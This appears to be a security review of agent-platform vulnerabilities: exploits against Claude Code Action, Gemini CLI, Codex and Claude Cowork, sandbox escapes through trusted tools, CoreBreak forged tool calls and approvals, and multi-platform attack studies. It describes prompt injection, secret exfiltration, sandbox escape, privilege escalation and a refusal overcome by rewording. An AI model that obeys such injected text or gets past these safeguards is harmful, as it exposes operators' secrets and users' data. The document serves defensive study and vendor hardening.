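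Claude Code Action runs Claude Code inside a GitHub workflow. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent's notes from the Black Hat talk, describes two ways to use it. An operator can write the prompt and choose the tools, or let people call the agent by mentioning it in an issue. Meged attacked Anthropic's defaults, which determine what tools run without approval in the second case.

Anthropic's default settings allowed several Git commands, which the agent needs to save its changes. Anthropic ran 23 checks on these commands for characters and patterns that attackers use to hide one command inside another. Meged found that an approved Git command has an ordinary option that names a program for Git to start. Using this option required none of those characters or patterns, so Git started a program of his choice and he could take every secret in the workflow. OpenClaw's checker had failed in much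 the same way with `sort`. Anthropic removed most shell commands from the defaults and required an explicit allowlist for the rest.

That changed the action's configuration, but Claude Code also had its own rules, which let it run more than forty read-only commands without asking. Only the commands on a second, shorter list were confined to the project's folder, so the others could read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data or gain privileges. Meged then found a way to steal data through an optional report, which published the result of every tool call on the workflow's summary page, including any secrets the agent had read. Anthropic closed that channel.

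The agent could still read the secrets, and Meged found another way to get them out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages skipped the permission prompt for about 98 sites, mostly programming reference sites. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. The agent's visits showed up in the site's public download statistics, so an attacker could use those statistics to work out a secret without the agent contacting the attacker's server. The developers had assumed that a reputable site contains only harmless pages. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected.

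This is the only one of the three rounds that the CVE number covers. Underhill's summary table puts the number next to remote code execution, which belongs to the first round, so a reader could easily think it covers the whole series. OSV lists a severity score of 6.0 under CVSS 4.0 and counts only harm to confidentiality, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* also lists 9.1 under version 3.1. Under the 3.1 formula, a flaw that harms only confidentiality can't score above 8.6, so whoever chose 9.1 must have assumed some other harm too.

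Each patch worked as Anthropic intended, but the patches only removed particular ways of running a program or sending out a result. The workflow still gave strangers' text to a model that could read secrets, so any new output channel could bring the problem back. The patches also helped Meged choose his next target, because he could see from each one what Anthropic now considered safe and unsafe.

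Other researchers found more ways to attack the same product, which makes it less likely that the weakness was confined to the part of the code where Meged found it. According to Inventive HQ, a technology site, Microsoft's threat researchers discovered that Anthropic had isolated the command tool from the workflow's secrets but had not isolated the tool that reads files. Anthropic mitigated this on 5 May. Vaughan (2026), in *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE*, reports that on 1 June GMO Flatt Security disclosed another flaw, with a severity score of 7.8, that let an attacker without an account on the project steal its secrets and push malicious code.

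### The allowlist that Gemini CLI ignored

Google's repository for Gemini CLI used the agent to sort new issues, which any GitHub user can open. Because no one was there to approve tool calls, the workflow ran Gemini CLI in a mode that approves them all automatically. Google recommended a strict allowlist so that the model could run only a few harmless commands.

In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the allowlist. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, explains that permitting one command for printing text in effect permitted every command. Arent adds that the platform checked the allowlist when it registered the command tool, but did not compare it with the command the model later asked to run.

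Google's second protection also failed. It ran the agent's commands in a separate process, with a copy of the environment variables that left out the secrets. But the parent process kept the originals, and the operating system allowed the agent's process to read them. By opening one issue, an attacker could therefore obtain the workflow's secrets and use them to gain write access to a repository that supplies software to a very large number of people.

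The advisory also covers a flaw that made Gemini CLI, in automated runs, trust whatever folder it was working in and load settings and environment variables from it. A stranger could therefore run code by putting their own settings or environment variables in a pull request that the workflow reviewed. Google credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with the reports.

Since version 0.39.1, released in April, Gemini CLI has applied the allowlist in the automatic mode and has not loaded a folder's settings until the operator declares the folder trusted. Google warned that both changes could break existing workflows, some of them silently. The GitHub action runs the latest version by default, so most users received the fix automatically, but operators who had specified a version had to upgrade themselves.

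In its advisory, Google rates the combined flaws 10.0, the maximum, and warns that either could let an attacker run code remotely. The high score is easy to defend for a public project, because the attacker needed no privileges and no help from anyone, and the operators at risk included those who had followed Google's advice. The score is much less relevant to someone who runs the agent only on trusted colleagues' code.

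The new trust rule also relies heavily on the operator, who declares a folder trusted by setting a single variable. The advisory tells operators who handle untrusted input to harden their workflows before setting it. An operator who skips the hardening to get a broken workflow running again restores the old behaviour. The advisory does not mention any change to the separation between the two processes, so the allowlist may still be what keeps a misled model from reaching the parent process's secrets.

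### Instructions left behind for the next Codex run

OpenAI used Codex in its own repository to find duplicate issues, and its workflow was more careful than Google's. According to Arent, one Codex run, which had no GitHub token, read the text submitted by strangers and classified the issue. Ordinary code, with no model involved, then checked that the classification was valid. A second Codex run, which held a token but never received the strangers' text, applied the label.

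However, both runs worked in the same folder. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md at the start of every run and follows it as instructions from the project. A malicious issue could make the classifying run write that file. The classification itself was fine and passed the check. OpenAI did not check the files that the run left behind, so the run with the token then followed the attacker's instructions.

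Arent describes the classifying run as having no tools, yet it wrote a file. OpenAI's repair made the sandbox read-only, so the old one had presumably still allowed changes to the project folder, whatever the prompt told the model about tools. OpenAI also split the workflow into two jobs, each with its own fresh copy of the project.

It is less clear how far this protects anyone else. Arent reports that OpenAI added AGENTS.md to the files the sandbox protects, which would help other users if the change applies to the product. Underhill reports only that OpenAI hardened its own workflows and documented the file as untrusted input. He also relays the researchers' warning that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may remain vulnerable. Those organisations would be wise to separate the stages themselves.

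### Claude Cowork on a personal computer

An agent that escapes its sandbox on a personal computer can expose everything the owner has stored there. 9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, gain full access to all files* describes two protections in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and is supposed to reach only the folders the user has selected.

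On 23 July the security company Accomplish AI published a way around both. Its researcher Oren Yomtov connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, and the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the virtual machine had writable access to the Mac's whole file system, not just the selected folder. Only the virtual machine's administrator account could use this access. The agent normally ran under an ordinary account, but it used a Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to become administrator. It could then reach anything the logged-in user could, including keys for other computers and cloud services.

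The developers had relied on account separation inside the virtual machine to protect files outside it. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls the Linux flaw a zero-day, meaning a flaw with no fix yet, but also reports that a fix had existed since mid-June. An up-to-date virtual machine would therefore have stopped the attack as Yomtov carried it out. Another flaw of this kind could still have given an attacker access to the shared file system, so Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the shared files read-only.

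Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud by default, in what Anthropic describes as a temporary environment that is separate from the user's computer and can't reach the user's network. This removes the attack route for people who keep the default, but people who run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they harden it themselves.

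Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed, based on the number of people running local sessions. SOCRadar, a security company, found no confirmed use of the attack outside the researchers' own test. Yomtov gave the agent its message himself, but an attacker would first have to influence the session, perhaps through a document in the connected folder.

The security company Armadin also reported a sandbox escape in Cowork for Windows, but Anthropic disputes the risk. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that the Windows service controlling the virtual machine checked that requests came from a program signed by Anthropic, so Armadin loaded its own code into such a program. The service then passed on two settings without checking them. One let Armadin run commands as the virtual machine's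 administrator, and the other turned off the restrictions on network access.

Anthropic answered within four days that this was not a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. It has a good case, since Armadin's attack started on the host and went into the virtual machine, and the "escape" led from an inner sandbox to the rest of the virtual machine, not back to the host. Someone who already controls a program on the host gains fairly little from this beyond a place to work that security software has trouble inspecting. An organisation that monitors its employees' computers might reasonably care about that. Still, the finding doesn't show that a misled agent could get out of the virtual machine.

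### Trusted software outside the sandbox

Yomtov's attack broke something inside the sandbox, but in most of the seven cases Pillar Security collected, the agent didn't have to. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports tests of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, the code editor Cursor and Google's coding environment Antigravity. Pillar also presented the cases at Black Hat, according to an SC Media article by its chief executive, Ziv Karliner.

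A coding sandbox usually lets the agent change files in the project folder and protects everything else. This can be unsafe because programmers' tools treat many project files as instructions. An editor may run a project's start-up tasks, or run the copy of a programming language it finds in the folder to check the version. It may also use Git to check for recent changes, and Git may then start a helper program named in the project's settings. These tools run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, so instructions the agent writes into a project file can later run without the sandbox's restrictions.

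The arrangement worked for years because a person had normally written those files or had at least chosen to download them. Now an agent that has just read a stranger's instructions can also write such files, and the editor can't distinguish them from files a person wrote or chose.

| Product | What let the agent past the boundary | Response listed by Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | a Python extension started a program the agent had altered | fixed |
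| Cursor | the editor's Git support acted on project data that the sandbox rules failed to recognise | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | the editor ran commands from a settings file in the project | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker, running outside the sandbox, accepted the agent's requests | fixed |
| Codex CLI | an allowlist approved a Git command by name and ignored its arguments | fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
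| Antigravity | the host ran a task that the agent had written | accepted as valid, rating lowered |
| Antigravity | the sandbox blocked known dangers and allowed everything else | accepted as valid, rating lowered |

Not every case fits the pattern equally well. In the Docker case, the agent left no file behind. It used a powerful program on the same computer to do what the sandbox forbade. The allowlist case resembles the first round against Claude Code Action, and the last case is an incomplete denylist like OpenClaw's environment filter. A stricter rule for the agent's own process could have stopped these last two cases, but not the altered Python program, because there the agent's process never broke a rule.

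The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had patched while Google downgraded its two cases. The four products come from only three companies, so Google must also be among the three that patched, presumably because of Gemini CLI in the Docker case. Cohen and colleagues list a single advisory for all three products in that case, so each may not have received its own fix.

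Google lowered the ratings because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing malicious text. This is consistent with its score of 10.0 for the workflow flaws, where a stranger could start the attack alone. But this reasoning probably understates how common the condition is, since programmers open unfamiliar repositories all the time and use agents partly to make sense of them. One of the two cases also bypassed a setting called Secure Mode, which users presumably turn on with untrusted projects in mind. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either case.

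Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handover between an agent and other software, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as general. However, most of its findings led vendors to make fixes, and Meged reached a similar diagnosis by studying different products with different methods.

### Paying for one bypass at a time

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He told Help Net Security that he had no complaint about the money, was not alleging bad faith, and did not consider the fixes inadequate or lazy. He objects that a bounty pays for one specific bug, so a vendor that pays and patches records the matter as closed, even if the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design in different ways. He contrasts this with Google, which called its own repair an "Update to the Trust Model" and so acknowledged that the fault lay in the design.

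Anthropic's reply about file reading is the best evidence for Meged's view. The ability to read files outside the project looked minor on its own, and Anthropic put it outside the threat model. It became serious when Meged added a way to publish the contents, and again when he got around Anthropic's fix by using the web tool. If someone at Anthropic had asked after the second round what else could carry a secret out of the workflow, the company might have found the web tool first, but a process that scores reports one at a time gives nobody a particular reason to ask.

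But fast individual fixes have value. In the first round, an attacker could run any program on the runner. By the third, the attacker had to extract secrets through download statistics instead, which takes much more work. Users couldn't have waited for a redesign, and redesigns can cause problems of their own, as Google's warning about broken workflows shows. The payments also kept a skilled researcher looking, and without three paid rounds there would have been much less evidence that the design was at fault.

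Describing a fix as a change to the trust model doesn't guarantee a deeper repair. Google's update was an important bug fix that made the platform enforce an allowlist operators had every reason to think it already enforced. The rule on trusting folders is closer to a design change, and it leaves the hardest decision to the operator. OpenAI described its separation of the two Codex jobs less ambitiously, but this change arguably went further because it removed the shared folder instead of extending the list of dangerous files in it.

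Meged proposes checking again wherever one component uses another's output, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". This would work well for a file like AGENTS.md, which a platform can refuse to load if an agent has changed it. Checking a reply is harder, because the component that publishes it can't easily tell whether the model has included a secret, especially a disguised one. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach therefore seems more dependable than inspecting everything it produces.

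A bounty programme also can't reward reports of behaviour the vendor doesn't consider a flaw. In February the security company Mindgard reported that all three coding agents treat a user's approval of a folder as permanent, so it covers any later change to the files by any contributor. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic closed the report as informative, OpenAI as informational, and Google as intended behaviour. The vendors have a point, because users prompted after every change would soon click without reading. But the agents could ask again only when a file that can start a program has changed, much as OpenClaw refuses to run a script that someone has edited since the operator approved it.

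Vendors therefore seem right to pay for each bypass and patch it quickly, as long as they don't stop there. A second report of a bypass at the same boundary could trigger a design review, and vendors could pay for explanations of why the boundary keeps failing as well as for new bypasses.

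## AWS, Google and Vercel tools that ran without a model's decision

At the same Black Hat conference, on 5 August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a pattern of flaws they named CoreBreak. Software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, accepted data shaped like a model's tool call without checking that a model had produced it. Unlike most of the attacks on coding agents, attacks using these flaws did not need to mislead a model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in several of them the model never ran, so neither the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) nor any filter on the model's input and output could stop them.

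### How a forged call reaches a tool

An agent platform stores the conversation it sends to the model as a list of messages, which can contain text, tool calls and their results. The vulnerable software checked that a tool call was present but not where it came from.

Suppose a shop's support agent has a tool that issues refunds, and the system prompt tells the model to look up the order and refund no more than the order's price. A customer who can add a refund call to the conversation, with the amount already filled in, can get a larger refund without persuading the model. The platform treats the call as the model's answer and runs the refund tool.

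Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* stresses that CoreBreak is separate from prompt injection, because a more resistant model would not have helped. Skipping the model matters even though Pirch and colleagues would treat it as untrusted anyway, because the attacker gets exactly the call they want on the first attempt. One of Google's flaws also let an attacker skip a person's approval.

The attackers needed quite different things beforehand:

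| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software wrongly accepted | Fix | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | permission to send requests to the harness | a tool call written by the caller | on AWS's servers, by 31 July | 8.6 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, approvals (CVE-2026-18236) | a way to add or change events in a session's history | a forged approval | version 2.5.0, 16 July | 9.3 |
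| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumable mode | a way to submit a message containing a tool call | a tool call written by the user | version 2.5.0, 16 July | none |
| Vercel's Codex package (CVE-2026-64650) | untrusted code already in a Linux sandbox | a process that mentioned a trusted file | version 1.0.29, 10 July | 6.3 |
| Vercel's OpenCode package (CVE-2026-64651) | untrusted code already in a Linux sandbox | a process that mentioned a trusted file | version 1.0.28, 10 July | 6.3 |

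The Hacker News found nothing in the advisories or CVE records about whether anyone had used these flaws against a live system before the fixes.

### AWS's managed harness

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its harness is a ready-made agent loop, and the operator chooses the model and tools. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the loop could run a tool without the model deciding to call it if the last message in a request contained a tool call. The caller could name only tools that the operator had configured, so an attacker could not exploit the flaw in a harness without tools.

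The caller also had to authenticate, but this may not have kept out many customers. An operator can let end users call the harness with their own login tokens. If the operator's application makes the call instead, it may pass on messages that customers wrote.

AWS now rejects any request whose last message contains a tool call before the request reaches the loop, and operators didn't have to install anything. Letting strangers compose whole requests is still unsafe. AWS's *Security and access controls* warns that callers can also choose where the harness gets its skills and change the model's settings, one of which can send the session's credentials to a server of the caller's choice. AWS leaves the removal of such fields to the operator's application.

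### Google's forged approvals

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a library for building agents. A developer can mark a tool as sensitive, and ADK then holds each call to it until a person approves the call. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), when the approval arrived, ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed approval, or that the arguments matched the original call in the session's history.

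An attacker who could add events to that history could therefore approve a call that the model had never made. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a practitioner's analysis of the flaws, adds that an attacker could approve a genuine call and swap its arguments. Before version 2.5.0, a stored approval was poor evidence that a person had seen the action that ran. This flaw is arguably the most serious of the CoreBreak flaws, because operators use approvals for actions they don't want to leave to a model.

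Google scored the flaw 9.3 on the assumption that the attacker needs no privileges and no special conditions. That assumption holds for an application that lets anyone submit events to a session. If only the server can write to the session history, an attacker would need another flaw first, so the score overstates the danger.

The other Google flaw affected resumable mode, an optional feature that lets an interrupted run continue later. In this mode, ADK could run a tool call contained in a user's message. Version 2.5.0, which also fixes the forged-approval flaw, rejects such messages. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that Google assigned a CVE number only to the forged-approval flaw because it affected the default configuration. An operator who searches by CVE number will therefore miss the resumable-mode flaw.

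### Vercel's trusted file path

Vercel's two packages connect its AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent works in a sandbox but can call tools that the application provides on the host through a relay, for example to look up a secret or deploy a website. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script.

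Whoever starts a program can influence its command line, so other code in the sandbox could include that path, pass the check and use the host's tools. The developers had assumed that only the helper would mention the path. The other code might come from a malicious dependency or build script, which a coding agent could easily run during ordinary work. Even if the sandbox correctly confined the code's own actions, the code could still reach the operator's cloud account through a tool.

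The repaired relay accepts a request only if its tool name and input match a tool call that the package has observed the model make. Each authorisation expires quickly and works only once. For operators who could not upgrade, NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* recommends keeping untrusted projects and dependencies out of the sandbox, or providing only tools that do nothing sensitive. The record for the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package by mistake, so operators should check the versions of both.

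### The shortcut that remained in Strands

AWS's fix covers only the managed harness. According to Ingber and Ivgi, the harness is built on Strands Agents, AWS's open-source library for building agents. They report that the Python version of Strands can skip the model in a similar way. When the latest message contains a tool call, Strands runs the tool immediately.

The developers added this deliberately, and the Strands Agents release notes for Python version 1.14.0 list it as a new feature. trackr.live describes it as a way to resume interrupted work. If an agent stops after the model has issued a tool call, the application can reload the conversation and continue from there. This is safe as long as only the library has written the messages.

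In April a contributor opened a pull request to remove the shortcut, warning that outsiders could use it to insert tool calls. The project closed the pull request on 19 June without merging it, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the main code on 5 August. AWS had published no separate CVE number or fixed version for Strands. It told the researchers that the behaviour was the customer's responsibility, and changed the documentation instead.

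Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* still says that the Python library runs a tool call in the latest message "with no model call in between" and that whoever wrote the call chooses the tool and its arguments. Operators therefore can't count on an upgrade to remove this shortcut.

An application that accepts only typed text, and checks that it is text before passing it to Strands, does not let a caller supply a tool call. An application is exposed if users' browsers send back the whole conversation with every message, or if it loads saved conversations from storage that other people can change. Operators who must accept such conversations can remove tool calls from the end, but must check again after each deletion because another tool call may now be last. Even then, a caller can mislead the model by forging the result of an earlier tool call.

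AgentCore customers can also run their own agent code on AWS's Runtime service without the harness. AWS's current documentation says Runtime provides "no server-side protection" against tool calls supplied by a caller. trackr.live warns that a common mistake in such code is to supply a default when the user's text is missing but not check that any input received is text.

AWS has a reasonable case for leaving this to its customers, since a library can't determine where an application got its messages, and removing the shortcut could break applications that resume work this way. But if the researchers are right about the harness, AWS's own engineers passed callers' messages to Strands without removing the tool calls, and other developers will probably make the same mistake. Strands also has a narrower way to resume, which restores only a tool call that the agent itself stored before an interruption.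 AWS could make that the default and require developers to turn on the broader shortcut.

### Linking each tool call to a model turn

To prove that a model asked for a tool, a platform has to record the request when the model makes it. The part of the platform that calls the model could store the session, the model's turn, the tool and the exact arguments where callers can't change them. Before running a tool, the platform would look for an unused record that matched in every detail. If it found one, it would mark the record as used and run the tool. Otherwise it would refuse the call. It would refuse the customer's forged refund because no record would match. Marking records as used would stop a customer who had once received a genuine refund from repeating the call to get another.

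Google's repaired check compares an approval with the original call in the session's history, so it depends on that history being trustworthy. It stops an attacker who can add only the approval, but an attacker who could also add a message that appeared to come from the model might be able to supply both the call and the approval. Rejecting tool calls in users' messages helps if the server decides who wrote each message, but not if callers can label their own messages, as they could with OpenClaw's owner flag.

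The AgentCore harness now keeps such a record for inline functions, tools that run in the caller's application. The harness stores the model's tool call in the session and waits. The caller then sends back only the result, which the harness accepts only if it matches a pending call. The caller can't make up a tool call, but it can still return a false result.

Vercel's packages rely on a component called a bridge to observe the model's tool calls. NVD describes the OpenCode bridge as running in a sandbox, so the new check may also depend on whether other code in the sandbox can tamper with the bridge.

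Some applications store the conversation only in the user's browser. The server can then use a secret key, which the browser never receives, to sign what it sends and later reject anything forged or altered. Vercel added signed tool approvals to its AI SDK after a separate finding that it credited to Anthropic's Claude model and security team. It merged that fix on 10 June, but developers have to turn signing on. A signature also doesn't stop a user from sending the same valid approval twice, so the server still needs an expiry time or a list of used approvals.

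Records like these would make attacks easier to find afterwards. trackr.live suggests searching an agent's logs for tools that ran without an earlier model turn. It warns that a simple search can miss a forged call late in a long run, because a genuine model turn near the start makes the whole run look normal. Lost log entries can also make a genuine call look forged. If the log entry for each tool call identified the model turn that requested it, an investigator could check each call separately.

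### Genuine calls that still need permission

Confirming that a model made a request doesn't establish that the request should be allowed. AWS's ready-made tools for Strands include one that runs shell commands after asking a person for approval. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733*, the model could fill in a setting that turned the approval prompt off. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model do this, and commands then ran on the host without approval. Because the model had made these calls, they would have passed a check for a record linking them to a model turn. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) describes another way to bypass an approval prompt, in the tool that runs Python code, affecting versions before 0.8.5.

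A platform therefore also has to check whether the caller may take the requested action with the given arguments. On its security blog, AWS recommends checking the arguments after the model chooses them and before the tool runs. Operators who provide tools through AgentCore's gateway can write policies that check every call this way.

Such checks would also have limited the harm from CoreBreak. If the refund tool had looked up the order itself and refused to pay more than its price, a forged call could not have obtained a larger refund. Proof of origin matters more when no simple rule separates good uses from bad ones and the operator relies on judgement. For example, if a tool sends emails on the shop's behalf, a rule can limit the recipients but can't easily filter out inappropriate messages.

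The tool also needs the identity of the user it is acting for. AWS notes that the harness does not pass an individual user's identity to the tools when callers sign in with AWS credentials. An operator who needs that identity has to set up a separate login for users. Otherwise, the refund tool might have to take the customer's name from the model's arguments, and a misled model could supply another customer's name.

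## Four agent platforms tested against the same attacks

Personal agents that several people can message also have trouble tracking whom they are acting for. In a May 2026 study, Pirch and colleagues ran sixteen attacks against four open-source platforms, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. On all four, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret. Researchers had found most of OpenClaw's flaws one at a time, which makes it hard to tell mistakes in OpenClaw from weaknesses that such agents share. Running the same attacks on several designs helps separate the two.

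### Platforms and procedure

The researchers sorted open-source agents into four categories and tested the highest-ranked GitHub project in each. OpenClaw is the feature-rich original. IronClaw, from NEAR AI, rebuilds the same idea with security as the priority. It runs many of its tools in a restricted environment where they can access only the workspace and a list of permitted web addresses. Nanobot is the minimal design, with a main loop of under 6,000 lines and most functions moved into tools. NemoClaw, the wrapper, is NVIDIA's hardened sandbox for OpenClaw. It runs an unmodified OpenClaw in a container and filters its network connections.

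Pirch and colleagues assumed an attacker who could message the agent as an approved contact or supply something it used, such as a skill, file or web page. The attacker knew the source code and default settings but had no direct access to the host. The study excluded web management pages, so stealing OpenClaw's gateway token through the Control UI would not have counted.

Each platform ran in its own virtual machine, which was reset to the same clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded events such as file changes and network connections, so the researchers did not have to rely only on the model's account of what it had done. They counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal in at least one of three trials.

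The main experiment used only one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers tested OpenClaw 2026.4.15, IronClaw 0.24.0, a specific snapshot of Nanobot's code, and a copy of NemoClaw 0.0.19 in which they had fixed a setup bug. They contacted NemoClaw through Telegram and the others through Matrix, another messaging service.

### Results by platform

In the table, "yes" means the attack succeeded, and "n/a" means the platform lacked the targeted feature or the test did not apply for some other reason.

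| Category | Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | text in a file makes the agent run a command | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tool access | a skill downloads and runs more code | yes | n/a | yes | yes |
| Isolation | a contact obtains another user's secret | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Isolation | a contact alters another user's data | yes | yes | no | yes |
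| Isolation | a skill reads another skill's private file | yes | n/a | yes | yes |
| Isolation | a skill overwrites the agent's memory | yes | n/a | yes | yes |
| Isolation | a contact identifies the agent's other contacts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sandbox | a contact changes the agent's own code | yes | no | no | no |
| Sandbox | a contact extracts the system prompt | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sandbox | a contact reads environment variables | yes | no | no | no |
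| Sandbox | a contact obtains stored credentials | yes | no | no | no |
| Sandbox | a contact changes the agent's settings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Network | a contact has the agent message a third person | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network | a contact has the agent fetch any web address | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Logs | a contact deletes log entries | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Logs | a skill evades the security audit | yes | n/a | n/a | yes |
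| **Total** | successes among applicable attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw let every attack through. The paper attributes this to OpenClaw's many features and immature code, and describes gaps between its documented security plans and its actual behaviour. For example, its security audit detected one dangerous function call only when the call was formatted in a particular way.

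Each of the other three platforms also had at least one serious weakness. They all disclosed one user's secret to another and messaged people who had not contacted the agent. The authors credit IronClaw's relatively good result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. Nanobot also let only seven attacks succeed, although more attacks applied to it than to IronClaw and its developers had aimed mainly for a small codebase.

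The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a container. The wrapper stopped five attacks that had worked on OpenClaw alone, all aimed at things it guards: the agent's code, its settings, the host's variables, stored credentials or an outside web address. It did not stop one skill from reading another's files or one user from reading another's messages, because both happen inside the container. Adding such a wrapper therefore protects the host from the agent but leaves the agent's users exposed to each other.

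### Defaults and approved contacts

Pirch and colleagues used recommended default settings where they could, arguing that ordinary users can't be expected to know which stricter settings they need. Both Nanobot's and OpenClaw's sandboxes are off by default. They turned Nanobot's on because the project recommends it, but left OpenClaw's off even though its guide also recommends sandboxing for strong boundaries. Nanobot then stopped all five sandbox attacks and OpenClaw stopped none. OpenClaw's five results therefore show how its default setup handles these attacks, but they don't measure how well its sandbox works.

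OpenClaw's security guide from May 2026 also included a hardened configuration that blocked commands and file tools and gave each contact a separate conversation. It would probably have stopped most of the attacks on files, settings and credentials, but it would also have disabled much of what people install OpenClaw to do.

Eleven of the sixteen attacks came from a contact the operator had approved. According to the guide, one gateway can serve one person or a group of people who trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's rights. In the July documentation, OpenClaw put all direct messages into one shared conversation by default. By these standards, a contact who asks for another user's secret has not bypassed anything, and the maintainers would probably close a report about it.

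That accurately describes what OpenClaw promises, but it is a weak defence of the defaults. An operator who lets a colleague message her agent may not realise that she has also given him access to her files and passwords. A malicious web page could also mislead the model into many of the same actions, even if no approved contact is hostile. The objection is stronger for the two network attacks, because people expect a personal assistant to open web pages and write to others. The success of those attacks shows that the platform lacks a limit that some operators would want and others would find a nuisance.

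### How much depended on the model

The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. The table gives the number that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. This fits the results for IronClaw well but those for OpenClaw rather badly. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all sixteen attacks with Qwen, but eleven of them failed with GPT-5.5.

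These lower numbers don't show that OpenClaw was safer than the main result suggests, because the researchers did not adapt their prompts to each model on OpenClaw, to save money. On IronClaw, a simple change of wording overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt, all three trials fail with probability $(1-p)^3$. An attack that works one time in five would count as a failure about half the time, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. This matters little if a fixed barrier, such as a read-only file, stopped the attack, but it matters a good deal if the model happened to refuse. The published results do not separate the two cases.

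Larger benchmarks confirm that model and platform have to be tested together. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, with five models. On OpenClaw, 69.7% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 and 21.9% with Claude Opus 4.6. SeClaw reduced the success rate with GPT-5.4 to 21.9%, partly by removing features, but hardly changed the rate with Opus. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, some kinds of attack succeeded more often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, and the success rate of instructions hidden in documents rose from 58% to 71%. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports a similar spread across models, with OpenClaw resisting between 17% and 83% of attacks.

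*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on different platforms. With Kimi K2.5, 8.3% of attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded on OpenClaw, compared with 66.7% on KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's hosted service based on OpenClaw. Those percentages would fit one and eight successes out of twelve, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the model alone can't account for it.

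NemoClaw looks much less useful in the benchmark than in the four-platform test. Niu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time on NemoClaw and 53.5% on OpenClaw, averaged over the five models. Their choice of tasks probably explains much of this. They planted credentials in the agent's own workspace, which lies inside the wrapper, and simulated the outside services, so a network filter had little real traffic to block. They also used releases from March, when NemoClaw was only days old.

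### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues derived their attacks by comparing agents to operating systems. When a program makes a system call to open a file, the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, checks whether the user has the right to that file. In the comparison, the model is an untrusted user, tools and skills are the system calls and programs available to it, and the core of the platform is the kernel. A kernel keeps enforcing its rules even when a phishing email deceives the user, and they want an agent platform to do the same when someone deceives the model. The gateway, which waits for outside messages and starts work in response, fits less neatly because models of an operating system usually leave out such a part.

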